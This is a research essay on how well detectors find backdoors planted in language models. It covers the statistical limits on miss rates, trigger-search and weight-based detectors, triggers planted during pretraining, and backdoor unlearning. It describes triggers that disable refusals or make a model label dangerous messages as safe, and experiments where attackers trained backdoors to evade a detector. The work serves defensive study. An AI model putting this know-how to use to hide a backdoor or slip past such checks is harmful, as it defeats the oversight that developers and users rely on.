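A recipe here means the base model, trigger, behaviour, share of poisoned examples and training method used to make a backdoored model. If a detector catches all of n backdoors that a tester drew independently from one recipe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on its miss rate for that recipe. The limit is higher if the detector misses any. Five misses in 41 give a limit of about 24%, and one miss in six gives 58%. If the detector raises no false alarms on 13 clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is still 21%.

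Even these limits are too optimistic, because the models were not independent draws. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output. Apart from the two downloaded ones, they came from 13 combinations of base model and fine-tuning method, each trained three times with different random seeds. The 24% figure therefore roughly describes what would happen if the team trained more models in the same way.

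Estimating how often the scanner misses new triggers requires counting the triggers tested, not the models. If the scanner finds all n triggers, the exact upper limit on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a single trigger, that limit is 95%, so even if the scanner had found that trigger in every model, we would have learned almost nothing about how well it finds others. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 randomly drawn triggers with no misses.

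Those 300 triggers would still have to come from the same source as the attacker's. If an attacker is at most R times as likely as the tester to choose any given design, the limit becomes 3R/n, as it does for test prompts. If the attacker uses a design the tester never plants, no finite R exists and the test gives no limit.

### Different triggers

Later experiments suggest that changing the recipe matters a great deal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. When they checked whether the model leaked its poisoned examples, only one of the 512 texts it wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's fixed-output models, by contrast, 54% to 95% of leaked texts contained the trigger, depending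 on the model family.

The two recipes differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Microsoft's team poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, or about 1,300, all with the same string. In the Harry Potter model, about 5% of the examples were poisoned, and they expressed the obsession in different words. The experiment also tested only the scanner's first step. Even one leaked example might help an attentive auditor.

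Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't depend on memorisation. They fine-tune a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one, because the trigger isn't in those prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, prompts about being deployed ranked highest, although they didn't set off the backdoor.

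This detector ranks topics for a person to inspect and gives no verdict, so it has no miss rate. The ranking helps only if the test prompts include a topic close to the trigger. In the experiment, the researchers added a few such topics by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and a matching clean model for each configuration. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence giving the year, names for Joe Biden, youth slang, and any discussion of Elon Musk. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and others made it hostile or made it label dangerous messages as safe. The defender knows which behaviour to look for, but not the trigger.

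The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each one caused the behaviour. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list, which a real defender couldn't do. Even so, the trigger came first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one, only ordinary jailbreaks.

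Jailbreaks also made the rankings hard to interpret. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made it label a dangerous message as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried finds every backdoor. They also think their collection lacks the most worrying triggers, because those would depend on the model's awareness of its situation rather than on a few words.

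A tester also can't count an undetected backdoor as a miss unless the backdoor works. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor for hostile answers succeeded 85% of the time in one model and 5% in another. Leaving out backdoors that fail is reasonable, but the miss rate then covers only those that work well. A weaker backdoor might still be useful to an attacker and could be harder to detect.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

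Khilar, who planted the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, also built a detector that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is useless on its own because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tuned models. After this comparison, "ledger" ranked first in the vocabulary for that backdoor.

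Khilar wrote down the rule before the final test and didn't change it afterwards, which prevents tuning the detector until it finds the planted triggers. The rule named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. By the formula above, that limits the miss rate to 19% if all 14 count as independent. But the backdoors used only six different triggers, and counting those instead gives a limit of 39%. All six were two words followed by a colon, so even that limit is little evidence about triggers such as a date or a topic. The models were also small, with at most about half a billion parameters, and triggered examples made up 12.5% of the training data.

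Training the clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate also caused false alarms on two of the six, until Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes. Another weights-only detector that the paper cites separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 (0.5 is chance) at 7 billion.

The detector did worst against an attacker who knew how it worked. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low while learning the backdoor. The detector did not identify the trigger in any of them, although the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't fall. Some layers still ranked the trigger first, so a detector that reported several candidates might have caught these models, though with more false alarms.

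Hiding from a detector isn't always so easy. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their method, and report that suppressing the signal weakened the backdoor. This result covers only one strategy for evading one detector, and a better strategy may exist. The miss rate depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the detector, so the 14 successes against ordinary backdoors did not predict the eight failures.

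### Triggers planted during pretraining

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model, which takes little compute. A backdoor from poisoned web pages would enter during pretraining and might leave different traces. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English language models that can be used to study this. The models have up to 24 billion parameters, and their developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Each trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French or German. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, and the largest model switched language 99% of the time.

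In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads most important for responding to the trigger and the ten most important for choosing the output language in normal use. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, far more than chance would explain, so the trigger seems to reuse machinery the model already had. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors that look for abnormal activity could therefore miss such triggers, but they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

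A detector that looks for signs of the behaviour itself could also fail. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text was French or English. After the French trigger, the classifiers for many later layers labelled the text English, although the model was about to write French. Those layers did contain the signal, since disrupting it stopped the switch, but in a form the classifiers didn't detect.

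Detection is much easier when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with and without the trigger almost perfectly. But the researchers used the trigger to select those features, so the result doesn't show how often an auditor without it would succeed. Many of the features that best detected the trigger also had little control over the behaviour, so switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language.

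A more hopeful possibility is that all backdoors share some internal mechanism, which would let a detector built on known backdoors find unknown ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues for this, using backdoors with different triggers and behaviours in different models. If it is right, results should carry over between recipes much better than the Harry Potter experiment suggests. But researchers can look for a shared mechanism only in backdoors they already know about, and an attacker who learned the mechanism could try to avoid it.

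### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

Planted backdoors could also help developers remove unknown backdoors without detecting them, if training away a known one reliably removed the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models, including two from the Gaperon family. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

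Removing one backdoor also suppressed some of the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger, or either of the letter-case triggers, also suppressed the French one. Training it to ignore the Bob trigger left the French one almost unchanged. The Bob and Alice backdoors usually survived the removal of the others. Further training on clean text did not suppress the backdoors, so forgetting alone does not explain these results. In Gaperon, removing either of the language triggers planted during pretraining also removed the other.

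Whether a backdoor survived depended strongly on how far the model's internal changes were from those that removing it directly would cause. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this distance and the surviving attack success rate was about 0.93. But the researchers could measure the distance only because they had both triggers. A developer who sees a planted backdoor disappear can't tell whether an unknown one was similar enough to disappear with it.

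All eight triggers were also sequences of three uncommon words. According to the paper, the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind, in which case a trigger of another form might survive. Fixed sentences were the hardest behaviour to remove this way, but they are also the type that Microsoft's scanner finds best, so using both methods could catch more than either alone.

### Comparison with canary audits

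| | Canary audit of DP-SGD | Planted-backdoor test of a detector |
|---|---|---|
| What a bad result proves | The true epsilon is at least a certain size | The detector misses some backdoors of that recipe |
| Hardest case to plant | Nearly known | Unknown for ordinary language models |
| Limit on the worst case | The proved epsilon | None |
| Effect of a better attack | Can raise measured leakage only up to the proved limit | Can raise the miss rate to 100% |

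In the proof for DP-SGD, the hardest case is an example whose gradient always reaches the clipping limit and points in a direction the other examples don't use. An auditor can insert such a gradient directly or, as with ClipBKD, try to produce one with a real example. Designers of backdoor tests have no such description of the trigger that is hardest to find. The undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have built also rule out a general theorem limiting the miss rate.

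The main difference is that a canary audit is backed by a proved bound. If the audit measures an epsilon of 0.5 and the proved bound is 2, someone may later find a better canary, but the bound of 2 still holds. If a detector finds every planted backdoor and someone later invents a better way to hide one, there is no proved bound on the detector's miss rate.

### Uses of a miss rate

Planted backdoors can refute claims about a detector. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 fixed-output backdoors made with this recipe. If it caught 99% of such backdoors, it would miss five or more out of 41 less than once in 10,000 tests. The five misses therefore rule out a 99% detection rate for this recipe, but they can't establish the rate for other recipes.

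Planted backdoors also let researchers compare detectors on the same models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors on their models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, caught 77% of the Llama backdoors, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, caught 42%, although the team gave it the exact output to look for. The ranking could change if the backdoors were planted another way, particularly one in which the model doesn't memorise its poisoned examples.

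A positive result needs little statistical support, because the auditor can check it by trying the suspected trigger. The miss rate matters when the scanner finds nothing. Suppose one in 100 models on a public repository has a backdoor made with Microsoft's recipe, and the scanner misses 12% of these and never flags a clean model. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of being backdoored, down from 1%. If half of the attackers instead use a method that the scanner never detects, the chance falls only to 0.56%. If all of them do, it stays at 1%. Testing the scanner on more planted backdoors would make the 12% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how many attackers use other methods.
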